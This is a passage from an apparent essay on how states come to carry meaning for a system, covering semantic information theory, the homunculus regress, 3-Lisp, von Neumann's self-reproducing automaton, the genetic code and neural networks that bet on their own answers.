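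| What the scrambling preserves | Bits | Chance of searching the right site | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site and the flowers | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The site | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Which pair of sites | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/4 | 0.3 |

The last figure is ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.3, so the value of the bird's information is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Scrambling the flowers leaves the 0.9 unchanged, but any further scrambling lowers it, so the bird has 2 bits of semantic information and a semantic efficiency of 2/3. If its memory is in the state for "site 3, blue flowers", the content of that state is that the food is at site 3 and that the flowers are equally likely to be blue or white.

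In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, an agent in the middle of a row of five places knows which one has food. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food one step away, so it makes no difference to the agent which of the middle three places the food is in. Grouping those three together leaves 1.37 bits, for an efficiency of about 0.6.

The same kind of grouping affects which meaning the theory assigns to the frog's signal. If a beetle would feed the frog as well as a fly, the theory treats the two as the same, which favors "food" over "fly". But it can't distinguish "food" from "small, dark, moving thing" unless the frog's surroundings contain some small, dark, moving things that aren't food.

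The theory also has trouble with error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert think misrepresentation occurs when information has negative value, as in a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Suppose a mutant bird remembers the right site perfectly but always searches one of the other three. It survives with probability 0.1, and scrambling its memory would raise this to 0.3, so its information has a value of −0.2. Yet by their definition its memory has the same content as the normal bird's, and that content is true. The bird is misusing an accurate memory, so the negative value here isn't a sign of misrepresentation.

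Another of their measures comes closer to ordinary error. It compares how often a particular state and a particular environment occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

log₂ [p̂(x₀, y₀) / (p̂(x₀) p̂(y₀))]

If the bird's memory is right 85 percent of the time and points to each wrong site 5 percent of the time, a correct memory scores log₂ (0.85/0.25), or about 1.8 bits. A wrong one scores log₂ (0.05/0.25), or about −2.3 bits. The negative score means the memory made the true location look less likely than it would have without any memory.

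### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to apply the theory to a standard model in biology and ecology, although a short study had already used it on synthetic cells. A simulated forager moves at a constant speed across a square containing about a thousand pieces of food, and steadily uses up fuel. It collects any food within a distance r and can detect food within 4r. It starts with half a tank of fuel, gains a tenth of a tank from each piece of food, and dies when the tank is empty. Viability is the forager's average lifetime.

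This forager stores nothing about the food in advance, so the information that matters is what it picks up along the way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this with transfer entropy, which is how much the environment now tells us about the system's next state if we already know its present state:

I(Y_t; X_t+1 | X_t)

When the forager detects food, it turns toward the food and travels in a straight line. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding a random error to each turn. At noise level n, the error is equally likely to be any angle up to n × 180 degrees either way, so each detection provides log₂(1/n) bits. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

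A little noise had almost no effect on how long the forager lived, but beyond a certain point its lifetime fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold and explain its location with simple geometry. If the food is 4r away and the forager can collect anything within r of its path, it can be off by about 14.5 degrees and still get the food. This corresponds to a noise level of about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. The threshold stayed the same at six different speeds and with four different ways of searching. With a completely random sensor, their formula gives an average lifetime of about 0.83 of the time a full tank lasts, because the forager still runs into some food by accident.

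However, the threshold isn't the amount of semantic information under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's exact definition. Even a tiny error makes the forager travel slightly farther, which shortens its life a little. If viability must stay exactly the same, we can't remove any information, and a perfect sensor provides an infinite amount. To get a useful number, Sowinski and colleagues have to ignore small losses, and somebody has to choose the largest loss to ignore.

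### Good and bad before red and round

A bird that remembers a site already divides the forest into sites. In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) ask where such categories come from, and sum up their answer as "death grounds meaning". (This is Michael Timothy Bennett, not the Jonathan Bennett of the unity condition.) They assume that the physical states that reach an organism are unlabelled. In their account, valence comes first, meaning that some states attract the organism and others repel it. Natural selection keeps organisms whose attractions help them survive. The organism then learns categories for whatever causes good and bad states, and even a neutral category like "red" begins as a complicated pattern of attraction and repulsion.

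They offer a theorem in support. Let E be the set of possible futures in which the organism stays viable, and let Ω be those that its current policy still leaves open. They score the policy as follows, and a lower score is better:

F = log₂ |E| − log₂ |Ω|

Suppose there are eight viable futures. A policy that leaves all of them open scores 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If a rule built into the organism, such as treating all red things alike, excludes four of those futures, the score rises to 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Bennett and colleagues conclude that an ideal learner would keep only one category fixed, the distinction between what is viable and what isn't.

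The theorem follows fairly directly from a score that counts every viable future equally and treats more of them as better. But an animal with little time to learn may benefit from giving up some of those futures. A frog's built-in response to small, dark, moving things makes it miss some good meals, but also lets it feed without much learning. So the theorem doesn't show that actual animals build all their categories from good and bad.

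Bennett and colleagues' example of a single cell that is attracted to glucose is more helpful. They say the cell is attracted without having any category for glucose, sweetness or hunger. If they are right, a state can be good or bad for a system without being about anything in particular from the system's point of view. That is much less than the bird has when it remembers site 3. They also draw conclusions about consciousness, but a system could have this kind of attraction whether or not it feels anything.

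### Who chooses the system?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that their results depend on where we draw the boundary of the system, how long we wait, and which starting probabilities we use. If we check on the bird after one minute instead of a year, its memory of the food has no value, because the bird wouldn't have starved by then even without the memory. For humans, they suggest times from about a tenth of a second, our fastest reaction time, to about a century.

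The answer depends just as much on where we draw the system's boundary. The spreadsheet that shows 48 will last as long as it would if it showed 47, so the number carries no semantic information for the spreadsheet. But suppose the system is the whole firm, including its staff and computers. If we swapped spreadsheets between firms, some firms would miss loan payments and go bankrupt, so the 48 would carry semantic information for the firm. This seems sensible, since it explains why the number matters without implying that it matters to the spreadsheet.

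The starting probabilities cause more trouble. Suppose half of a collection of lumps are ice in the Arctic and the other half are sandstone in the Sahara. What a lump is made of carries 1 bit of information about the climate. If we randomly reassign the lumps between the two places, a quarter of them will be ice in the Sahara and will melt. The probability that a lump stays solid falls from 1 to 0.75, and keeping it at 1 requires the full bit. By the definition, the lumps have 1 bit of semantic information about the climate and an efficiency of 1, which is higher than the bird's.

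The definition doesn't rule out this collection, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert could say it is a silly one to study, just as they compared hurricanes only with other hurricanes over warm water. Bickhard's theory does rule it out, because ice has only one way of staying frozen and can't switch to another when it gets warm. For a state to mean something to a system, the system has to use the state to choose what it does, as well as doing worse when the state matches the world less well.

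Swampman, the copy of Davidson accidentally created by lightning, raises a similar question. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a theory that doesn't depend on a system's origin or history. But across all the creatures that lightning might have made, memories would match surroundings only by chance, so there is no stored information to scramble. Swampman does, however, begin to pick up information as soon as he looks where he is going, and that information may keep him from drowning. Under their theory, he would therefore have meaningful perceptions almost immediately but not meaningful memories.

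Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that we could choose the boundary, the time and the starting probabilities less subjectively by picking those that maximize semantic information. They think this might even be a way to discover agents in the physical world. But they leave open which of their measures to maximize, and we could identify different agents depending on the measure.

### Thoughts that keep nobody alive

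An accountant may believe that Neptune has rings. This belief will almost certainly never affect whether she survives, so it is meaningless under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory. Yet she seems to understand it as well as she understands her firm's debts.

An animal's information can also lead to its death while working as it should. A male honeybee dies when he mates. If we scrambled what he senses about where the queen is, he would probably live longer, so this information has a negative value for him. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account of error, he misrepresents the world when he finds her. We could avoid this result by treating the colony or the family line as the system, but then the information would matter to the colony or the line rather than to the bee who sensed the queen.

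Bickhard has a better answer, because he doesn't require each thought to help its thinker survive. On his view, a state's content lies in the further interactions it indicates, and these can form a very large web. Someone away from home still takes her living room to be accessible, even if she would need a plane, a taxi and a train to get there. He treats an object as a pattern of possible interactions that stays the same when we move the object or walk around it. To explain thoughts about numbers, he proposes that a higher-level process in the mind interacts with a lower-level one and represents features of how the lower one works. The account is only a sketch, and it isn't obvious which interactions could distinguish Neptune's rings from another faint object in a telescope. But it suggests that a system may have to keep itself going to have meanings at all, without each meaning having to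 help it do so.

Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, go further and don't require persistence to be the goal. If a parrot squawks a violent threat, we understand the words but aren't frightened, because the threat has no bearing on what we are trying to do. On their theory, information means something to an agent, in a deeper sense than understanding the words, when the agent can trace it through its predictions and plans to its top-level goals. Staying alive can be one of those goals, but a designer can also supply them, as when a vacuum cleaner is built to keep floors clean. Thórisson and Talevi intend the theory to apply equally to animals and machines.

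This easily covers an accountant who wants to win a quiz on astronomy. It is less clear that an assigned goal gives a machine meanings of its own. If a cleaning robot finds a cleaning method that badly scratches the floors, the people who live there have something to lose, not the robot.

### Robots, simulations and worms

Shea's robot, which settled into stopping at a charging point because charging kept it going, would end up with a flat battery if we scrambled the link between its internal states and the charger's position. If we measure viability by the probability that the robot is still running in a week, its information about the charger's position has a high value. If we measure viability by negative entropy, that information has almost no value, because a robot with a flat battery is still an orderly arrangement of metal and plastic. By that measure, the robot is more like a rock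 than a bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, so their theory alone doesn't settle whether the robot's states mean anything to it.

Enactivists can point out that a bird can't be revived after a month without food, because the process that powers its body also keeps it in repair, but we could recharge the robot after a year in a cupboard. This difference is important, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out until its metabolism has practically stopped and revive years later when it gets wet. A robot that found its own energy and replaced its own worn parts would also be much closer to an organism. Bennett and colleagues object that a living thing adapts at every level, from its cells upward, whereas software adapts only at the top. That may explain why organisms learn from so little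 data, but it doesn't show that such a robot would have nothing at stake.

Simulations are a harder case. The forager has a semantic threshold of 3.6 bits, and Sowinski and colleagues say that its viability comes from within the model, not from an outside standard. But they decided that an empty tank would end its life, and that its lifetime was what counted. The computer lasts just as long whether or not the forager finds food. As with the spreadsheet's debts and sheep, we could relabel the fuel as cash and the food as customers. The program does stop when a certain number reaches zero, but the programmers make this stand for death.

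A computer worm doesn't depend on labels in this way. It is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and it will disappear if people delete its copies faster than it makes new ones. Suppose it keeps a list of machines with a certain security flaw. If we scrambled the list, the worm would make fewer copies and be less likely to survive. Suppose also that when one method of entry fails, the worm records the failure and tries another. It then seems to have a simple version of everything Bickhard requires. He might accept this, since he hopes his theory will show how to build machines with genuine representations. Anyone who thinks the list means nothing to the worm has to require something more than persistence and the use of errors, such as a body that makes its own parts, or consciousness.

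## How could a system read its own states without an inner reader?

A computer worm's list of vulnerable machines has an effect only because another part of the worm reads it. This raises no problem if "reads" just means that the list makes the worm do something. But if it means that this part understands the list, we have explained the worm's understanding by putting a smaller reader inside it, and we still have to explain how that reader understands anything.

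### The homunculus regress

John Locke compared the mind to a dark room with a small hole that lets in light and casts a picture of the outside world on the wall. Szangolies (2021), in *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality*, uses this comparison to introduce the problem of the inner reader. If the picture shows an apple on a table, someone has to be in the room to use the picture to find the apple. If that person sees the picture by having another picture of it in his head, someone in his head has to see that one. Philosophers call this inner person a homunculus.

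The regress follows from two assumptions:

1. A state means something only if something interprets it.
2. To interpret a state is to be in another state that means something.

By the first assumption, the picture (R₀) needs an interpreter, and by the second, the interpreter must be in a meaningful state, R₁. R₁ then needs R₂, which needs R₃, and so on. Each state has no meaning until it gets it from the next, so no state in the series ever has any meaning to pass on. An endless series is harmless when its starting point doesn't depend on what follows. If it is raining, it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but the rain doesn't depend on any of these further truths.

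We can stop the regress by giving up one of the assumptions. In Millikan's account of the bacterium, for example, the swimming machinery responds to the magnet without being in a further state that means anything. We could also keep both assumptions and let R₀ interpret itself, though Szangolies, following the philosopher Kenneth Williford, warns that this leads to a second regress. If R₀ represents everything about itself, it must also represent that it represents itself, that it represents this, and so on. Similarly, a perfectly detailed map of an island, lying on that island, would have to show a smaller map, which would show a smaller one still. But a rougher map could show itself as a dot, so the second regress arises only if the self-representation has to be complete.

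### Instructions that a machine carries out

Computer scientists use "interpret" in a way that doesn't require the second assumption. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describe a "physical symbol system", a machine that stores physical patterns called expressions and can create, change and destroy them. They define two relations:

- An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it.
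- A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and enables the system to carry it out.

A stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, reads its own states without an inner reader whenever it runs an instruction. Suppose memory cell 20 contains a code that means "copy the number in cell 31 into cell 32", and the program counter has reached 20. The control unit loads the code. Part of the code sets the switches for copying, and the rest selects the two cells. The number is now in cell 32 as well, and the counter moves on to 21.

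The regress stops at the control unit, which doesn't need a description of copying because its wiring responds to the code in the right way. The control unit doesn't interpret the number it copies, which could represent a debt, a letter of the alphabet or an instruction in another program.

Newell and Simon add that a symbol can designate any expression, that there is an expression for every process the machine can carry out, and that the machine can create or change any expression. Such a machine can write new instructions for itself and then follow them. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) traces this idea back to Alan Turing's universal machine. If we give that machine a coded description of any Turing machine, including itself, and some input, it produces what the described machine would have produced from that input.

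By these definitions, a spreadsheet interprets some of its own states. The formula =A1*B1 designates a multiplication, which the program carries out. Many spreadsheets also have a function that displays another cell's formula as text, so the same characters can be an instruction in one use and data in another.

Newell and Simon intend designation to cover objects outside the machine too, but applying it to those objects raises the disjunction problem. Suppose a robot stores the expression "cup 3", which makes it look for a certain cup and pick it up. If it picks up a mug instead, its behavior depends on the mug, and the definition gives us no reason to call this a mistake.

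In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell hypothesizes that symbols in this technical sense include the ones people use every day. In his work on knowledge, he also argues that a data structure needs an interpreter, by which he means the whole active system that uses it. The data structure represents something because all the procedures together transform it in ways consistent with a certain interpretation. This is an improvement because no single part has to do the understanding. But the procedures may be consistent with several interpretations, as they were in the adding circuit.

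### A program that can change how it runs

An ordinary program can change its data, and sometimes its instructions, but it has little access to the process that is running it. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language that removed this limit.

3-Lisp is based on Lisp, in which programs are lists and can also work on lists. In 3-Lisp, the expression (+ 2 3) designates the number five, and the machine simplifies it to 5, which designates the same number. With a quotation mark in front, '(+ 2 3) designates the expression (+ 2 3), so the machine leaves it as it is. The quotation mark distinguishes mentioning an expression from using it.

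3-Lisp's new feature was the reflective procedure. Suppose a program that calculates interest reaches the variable "rate", which has no value. Most programs would stop with an error message. A 3-Lisp programmer could instead write (safe rate), where "safe" is a reflective procedure. It receives three things as ordinary data: the expression "rate", a list of all the variables and their current values, and a description of what the program was about to do with the result. If "rate" isn't on the list, the procedure can supply 0.05 and let the calculation continue. It could also discard the description of what comes next, so that the rest of the calculation never happens.

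Smith thought this causal connection was essential. In 3-Lisp, changing the description of a process changes the process itself, whereas changing the course recorded in a ship's logbook doesn't turn the ship.

But something also has to run the reflective procedure. In Smith's design this is another processor, which is itself a 3-Lisp program, so a third processor has to run it, and so on forever. This is the homunculus regress in software. It doesn't stop the program from running, because almost all of these processors would only run the one below in the standard way, so the real machine can skip them. It runs ordinary code directly and creates a higher level only when a reflective procedure needs one. The program behaves as if there were endless levels, but it ultimately runs on a routine that is not written in 3-Lisp and that it can't inspect.

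The information available to "safe" is all about the program. It can show that "rate" has no value, but not that the bank has just raised its interest rate. Smith specified what expressions designate separately from the processing, and designed the processing to respect those designations. He did not think that processing alone determines them.

### Von Neumann's automaton

3-Lisp relies on engineers to provide the machine that finally does the reading. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another reader like its own.

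Von Neumann was thinking about reproduction rather than meaning. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that von Neumann thought self-replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it. He wanted to know what machines need for their descendants to be able to grow more complex.

Reproduction has a regress of its own. Some early biologists believed that every organism contains a tiny, ready-made copy of its offspring. But if the offspring is also going to reproduce, the tiny copy must contain an even tinier one. Von Neumann replaced the copy with a description. If we write Φ(X) for the description of a machine X, his automaton has three working parts:

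- a constructor, A, which builds whatever the description specifies: A + Φ(X) → X
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description: B + Φ(X) → Φ(X)
- a controller, C, which decides when A and B do their work.

A constructor alone isn't enough. If we give A its own description, it builds another A, but the new one has no description and can't reproduce. We could try to include the description in what it describes, but then it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another. Von Neumann avoided this by describing only the working parts and leaving the description to the copier:

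1. The copier makes three copies of Φ(A + B + C) and destroys the original.
2. The constructor follows one copy, builds a new A + B + C, and uses up that copy.
3. The controller gives the second copy to the new machine and keeps the third.

Both machines now have the working parts and a description, so each can build another copy. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, while the constructor follows it as instructions. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) emphasizes the role of von Neumann's controller, or "supervisory unit", in keeping these two uses separate.

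A sentence can use the same trick:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The sentence contains a description of part of itself and an instruction to use that description twice. Anyone who follows the instruction will write the whole sentence again, even though the sentence doesn't contain a complete description of itself.

The automaton can also evolve. Suppose it has an extra part, D, such as a light sensor, and a copying error changes D to D′ in the description. The parent still has the old sensor, but its offspring will have the new one and will pass it on. If we damage the parent's sensor without changing the description, the offspring's sensor will be undamaged.

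To the constructor, each instruction in the description stands for a part or a step in building. Rocha notes that this presupposes a fixed set of building blocks, since the same description would produce something else with different ones. He also warns that "interpretation" is a confusing word here, because the constructor reads the description roughly as a compiler reads a program. He would reserve the word for symbols that can have alternative meanings for an organism dealing with its environment. A description of a better light sensor may survive because the surroundings are dark, but the constructor gets only building instructions from it, not the information that it is dark outside.

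*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies von Neumann's scheme to language models. A complete description of a model would include all its weights, but *Dalek* (2026) points out that the model can't access them while computing its output.

### Symbols that read themselves

Szangolies proposes that patterns like von Neumann's automaton exist in the brain and serve as its symbols. Each pattern, or replicator, contains a description and the machinery that reads it. The symbol is therefore its own user, which is meant to stop the first regress. The second regress doesn't start, because a replicator can copy its description without representing that it does so.

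He illustrates this kind of self-access with a short computer program that reconstructs its own code, counts the characters, and checks for a question mark. If it finds one, it outputs a message that it will copy itself, and then does so. But he cautions that doing this doesn't mean the program knows anything about itself, just as a program that prints "Socrates is mortal" doesn't believe it. The program also depends on a computer to run it, whereas a replicator includes its own constructor.

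A symbol that reads only itself would not be much use for finding apples. In the earlier version of the theory, selection was supposed to connect replicators with the world. The senses set up conditions in the brain under which slightly different replicators compete. The ones that fit best spread, and the dominant one controls what the body does. Suppose someone enters a dark room and sees a jacket hanging on a door. At first a "stranger" replicator is dominant, and he gets ready to run. As he keeps looking, the conditions in his brain change, and a "jacket" replicator takes over.

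In this version, a state is about whatever the actions it causes are directed at. If a state makes someone reach out, grab and bite in a way that makes sense only if there is an apple in front of him, the state is about an apple.

### Objections and replies

One reader of this earlier version asked what would happen if the person glanced into the dark room and never came back. The "stranger" replicator would never be replaced, so it is unclear what would make it mistaken. Szangolies replied that the person wouldn't notice his error and might report a break-in to the police, although there had never been a stranger.

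That would obviously happen, but it doesn't answer the question. We can call the man wrong because we already know that his state is about strangers, and the theory was supposed to explain what makes it about them. In the same reply, Szangolies said that a replicator's reference is ultimately grounded in the conditions the senses set up in the brain, not in the outside world. But the jacket may have set up exactly the conditions a stranger would have, and then the replicator fits them perfectly.

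The reader also asked which of two things a replicator represents if both would select it. Szangolies answered that we then can't tell them apart and will have the same beliefs about both. On this view, a word like "water" refers to the conditions that any sufficiently similar liquid produces in us, and its meaning is entirely in the head. This is consistent, but it leaves much of what he wanted to explain unexplained, since the man in the dark room was afraid of a stranger, not of a condition in his brain.

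Someone else asked whether a waterfall means something to the rock it moves, since the water makes the rock do something. Szangolies replied that the rock only reacts, whereas an action can succeed or fail. This is a good distinction, but it doesn't come from von Neumann's design. It requires a standard of success, which earlier theories took from natural selection, learning, or the need to stay alive.

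Szangolies's most interesting reply concerns the disjunction problem. An oddly shaped pear might cause the same state as an apple, so causes alone don't show that the state is about apples. Actions alone don't either, because someone who wants to make applesauce needs a working stove as well as an apple. Szangolies suggests counting only things that both cause the state and make the resulting action succeed. This rules out the stove, which doesn't cause the state, and the pear, which won't make applesauce, and may leave just the apple. It also rules out the image on the retina, which causes the state but isn't an ingredient. It wouldn't always leave a single answer. For the frog, the things that both cause a snap and make it succeed are small, dark, moving things that are also food, and we still don't know which part of that description belongs in the content. Szangolies offered this only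 as an idea that needs more work, and he accepts that the theory still has an underdetermination problem.

He also admits that he doesn't know how the brain would select the right replicators. A brain mechanism that compared each replicator with the outside world would already need to represent the world, so the replicators would be unnecessary. Natural selection doesn't have this problem because it involves no comparison; frogs that miss too many flies starve. A brain could perhaps use hunger or reward in a similar way. But then the feedback would connect the brain's states with the world, as in Shea's theory, and it isn't clear what self-reproduction would add.

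### From self-reference to apples by logic

In the 2021 version, Szangolies tries to get from self-reference to the outside world by means of logic. He supposes that a replicator can prove theorems about its own code, and that it acts only when it can prove that acting will achieve its goal. Let a mean "the replicator takes this action", let G mean "the goal is achieved", and read □ as "the replicator can prove that". The rule is:

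a ↔ □(a → G)

The action appears on both sides, so the rule refers to itself. But a theorem of provability logic allows us to remove the self-reference, and the result is:

a ↔ □G

If the replicator can prove G, it can also prove that acting leads to G, so it acts. Conversely, if it can prove that acting leads to G, the rule makes it act. It can also prove that it has this proof, so it can prove that it will act and therefore that G will be achieved.

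Szangolies concludes that the replicator's state is about the goal, and that reaching for an apple is equivalent to believing that there is an apple and that eating it will provide food.

The logic is right, but it doesn't show this. The result contains only the goal, G, not the apple, and Szangolies assumed from the start that G was about getting food. The result is also the same for every action. If the replicator follows this rule for both grabbing the apple and whistling, with food as the goal, each action is equivalent to □G. It will therefore do both or neither, and the formula can't explain why grabbing is about the apple and whistling isn't.

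Szangolies discusses another difficulty at length. Before a replicator builds a successor, it has to prove that the successor will do only what serves the goal, so it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two reason in the same way, the replicator has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" can already prove φ. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. The replicator could get around this by using a stronger system of logic than its successor, but then its parent must have used a stronger one still, and so the regress returns, this time going back through its ancestors.

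Szangolies meets another form of the same regress with a box that has four switches and three lamps. Like the adding circuit, the box computes different functions depending on whether "up" and "lit" stand for 1 or 0, and reading the digits from right to left gives another function. He suggests that a replicator settles which scheme applies by having one on its own tape. But the tape can only pair one mark with another, and something still has to connect the mark for "up" with the actual switch. He agrees that this connection can't be a further computation, because we would need another scheme to determine which computation it was.

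He ends both regresses by appealing to intrinsic properties, which are what things are like in themselves, apart from their relations to other things. He compares them to a model in mathematics. The axioms of arithmetic leave some statements undecided, but each is true or false in any particular model. In the same way, he argues, a replicator's intrinsic properties can settle whether it builds a successor, even though it can't prove that it should. He identifies these properties with the felt qualities of experience and says no theory can describe them.

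This is a serious drawback, because von Neumann's design was attractive for having steps we can follow, and now nobody can describe the step that connects a symbol with the world. Szangolies also leaves open whether the brain contains any such replicators. He suggests looking at the two-way connections between the cortex and the thalamus, and at artificial neural networks that reproduce their own weights.

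### Genes that help to make their own readers

Von Neumann came up with his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Howard Pattee, a physicist who moved into theoretical biology, thought what happens in a cell is the simplest real case of symbols with meaning. He called it semantic closure.

A gene is a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters. When a cell uses a gene, it first makes a working copy in RNA. A molecular machine called a ribosome then moves along the copy three letters at a time. Carrier molecules bring it amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Each carrier pairs with a particular triplet at one end and holds an amino acid at the other. The ribosome joins the amino acids together in order, and the chain folds into a protein.

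The triplet AUG stands for the amino acid methionine, but it doesn't look like methionine or bind to it. The connection depends on enzymes that attach each amino acid to the right carriers. In 1962, François Chapeville and colleagues let an enzyme attach cysteine to its carrier, then chemically turned the cysteine into another amino acid, alanine. The alanine went into the protein where the cysteine should have gone, so the ribosome evidently didn't check the amino acid itself.

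The genes for these enzymes use the same code, so the cell needs the enzymes to read the genes and the genes to make the enzymes. This is the closure in Pattee's phrase. The cell makes its own decoder, so it doesn't need an engineer to supply one, as a computer does. If it stopped making the enzymes, it would soon be unable to read its genes.

Every new cell can get started despite the circle because it inherits a working set of enzymes from its parent. But the circle makes it hard to explain how the first such system arose. *Dalek* lists bootstrapping, which Barry McMullin identified in 2000, among the open problems for self-reproducing automata.

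A cell determines what its triplets stand for more fully than the switch box determines which function it computes. The triplet UGA normally means "stop here", but in human mitochondria, which have their own genes and carriers, it stands for the amino acid tryptophan. The meaning depends on the machinery that reads the triplet, and an observer can't change it by choosing different labels. The code is still arbitrary, since a cell could use a different one if all its genes changed to match. Rocha compares this with a language in which "lion" meant "chair". Changing the code without changing the messages is dangerous, as it would be for English speakers to follow an instruction written in that language to sit on a "lion".

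The enzyme for isoleucine can even make something like an error, because it sometimes picks up valine, a slightly smaller amino acid. A second site on the enzyme removes most of the valine before it can get into a protein. That site can fail too, so it can't be what makes valine wrong. The natural explanation is that valine is wrong because cells do worse when their proteins contain it in isoleucine's place, which is the kind of standard that teleosemantics proposes.

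However, all of this is about the cell. As Rocha says, genes specify a string of amino acids, and the chemistry of folding determines the rest. Genes don't describe what the protein does, let alone the world it acts in.

Cells do have states that seem to concern their surroundings. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a protein normally blocks the genes for digesting lactose. When lactose enters the cell, a substance made from it makes the protein release the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzymes it needs. We can reasonably say that the unblocked genes indicate lactose because lactose causes the change and the response helps the bacterium feed, not because the genes help make their own readers. We can still ask whether the state means "lactose" or "food". Semantic closure explains how a cell can have a code without an outside reader, but not how the code could be about anything outside the cell.

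### Features that these designs share

- Part of the system responds to a state in a regular way without first having to understand it.
- The same state can serve as an instruction and as material to copy or inspect.
- Something keeps the two uses apart, such as a program counter, a quotation mark, von Neumann's controller, or the different enzymes that copy DNA and read it.
- Changing the stored description changes what the system, or its offspring, does next.
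- At the bottom there is wiring or chemistry that does the reading without being read.

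## Must a system represent its own representations?

Some philosophers and psychologists think that a state means nothing to a system that is incapable of metarepresentation, because the state only affects what the system does. Metarepresentation means representing a representation as a representation. An accountant who believes that her firm owes $48,000 does this when she wonders whether her belief is right. A cell reads its genes without treating them as a message that might be wrong, so on this view the genes mean nothing to the cell.

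### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. For example, when the inputs were "Maria" and "wife", the network had to produce "Roberto". Each name had its own input unit, so nothing in the inputs showed who was Italian. But *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) explains that some of the network's inner units came to respond to nationality, because this helped it get the answers right. The network could use this information only to complete family relationships, not to sort the names by nationality.

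In 1993 the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described this as knowledge in the system that is not yet knowledge for the system. Some animal behavior also fits this description. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. In *Learning and Labeling*, Dennett (1993) notes that the evolutionary reason for this is obvious to us but means nothing to the cuckoo.

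Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that children get from one kind of knowledge to the other by "representational redescription", in which a child first learns to do something well and then recodes what she has learned in a form she can use for other purposes. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, illustrates the theory with drawing. At first a child can draw a person only by running through a fixed routine. Later she can access its parts, so if someone asks her for a man who doesn't exist, she can leave out a leg. Later still she can swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith found that, in several areas, children reach the first level at three or four, the second at about five, and a third, at which they can also describe what they know, at six or seven.

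Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a neural network could do something similar by keeping its trained connections and pruning the least useful units from a copy. The copy would do the original task less well but be easier to use elsewhere. They did not build such a network.

Abrahamsen explains the drawings differently. The child already has concepts of legs and arms, and she gains the ability to apply them to her drawing routine without needing a new description of it. Carassa and Tirassa also argue that the theory is really about how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. If so, knowledge can be "for" a system to different degrees, depending on how many things the system can do with it. A bee that uses one memory of a field both to fly there and to dance about it does better by this measure than Hinton's network, and it doesn't need to represent its memory as a memory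 to do so.

### A network that bets on its own answers

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans (2011) says that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature but doesn't know that it is, and doesn't care whether the room is hot or cold. He proposes that a system becomes aware of its states by learning to redescribe them to itself, provided that it also learns to value some of them more than others.

Cleeremans and colleagues built a simple model of the first part of this. One network learned to recognize seven-segment digits, like those on a digital watch. A second network received the activity of the first one's 100 inner units and made either a high or a low bet. Training rewarded high bets when the first network was right and low bets when it was wrong. Early on, the second network nearly always bet low, which worked well because the first network was nearly always wrong. By about the 40th round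 of training, the first network was right half the time and the bets were no better than chance. After that, the second network switched to high bets, and its betting improved again.

The second network's betting doesn't show much, because a rule that ignored the inner units could do the same. Suppose the rule always bets low while the first network is mostly wrong, and always bets high once it is mostly right. When the first network is right 10 percent of the time, 90 percent of the bets will be good. At 50 percent, half will be good, and at 90 percent, 90 percent will be good again. We need to know whether the second network can pick out the particular answers that are wrong.

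Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used a better design in *Know thyself*. Their first network was trained to reproduce its input, and the second based its bets on the mismatch between that input and the first network's output. They wanted to model GY, a patient with blindsight, who can often locate things in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. When experimenters showed GY faint stimuli there, he was right 74 percent of the time but bet high on only 18 percent of his answers. To imitate this, Pasquali and colleagues added noise to the networks' inputs. The networks were then right 78.5 percent of the time, but only 48.5 percent of their bets were good, compared with 66 percent for clear inputs.

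However, a network that always bet high would have made 78.5 percent good bets with the noisy inputs. The total mixes up the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the willingness to bet high. We can separate them by using the published figures to calculate how often the answer was right after each kind of bet:

| | Answer right when the bet was high | Answer right when the bet was low |
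|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 67% | 76% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 97% | 69% |
| Networks, noisy inputs | 94% | 72% |
| Networks, clear inputs | 92% | 66% |

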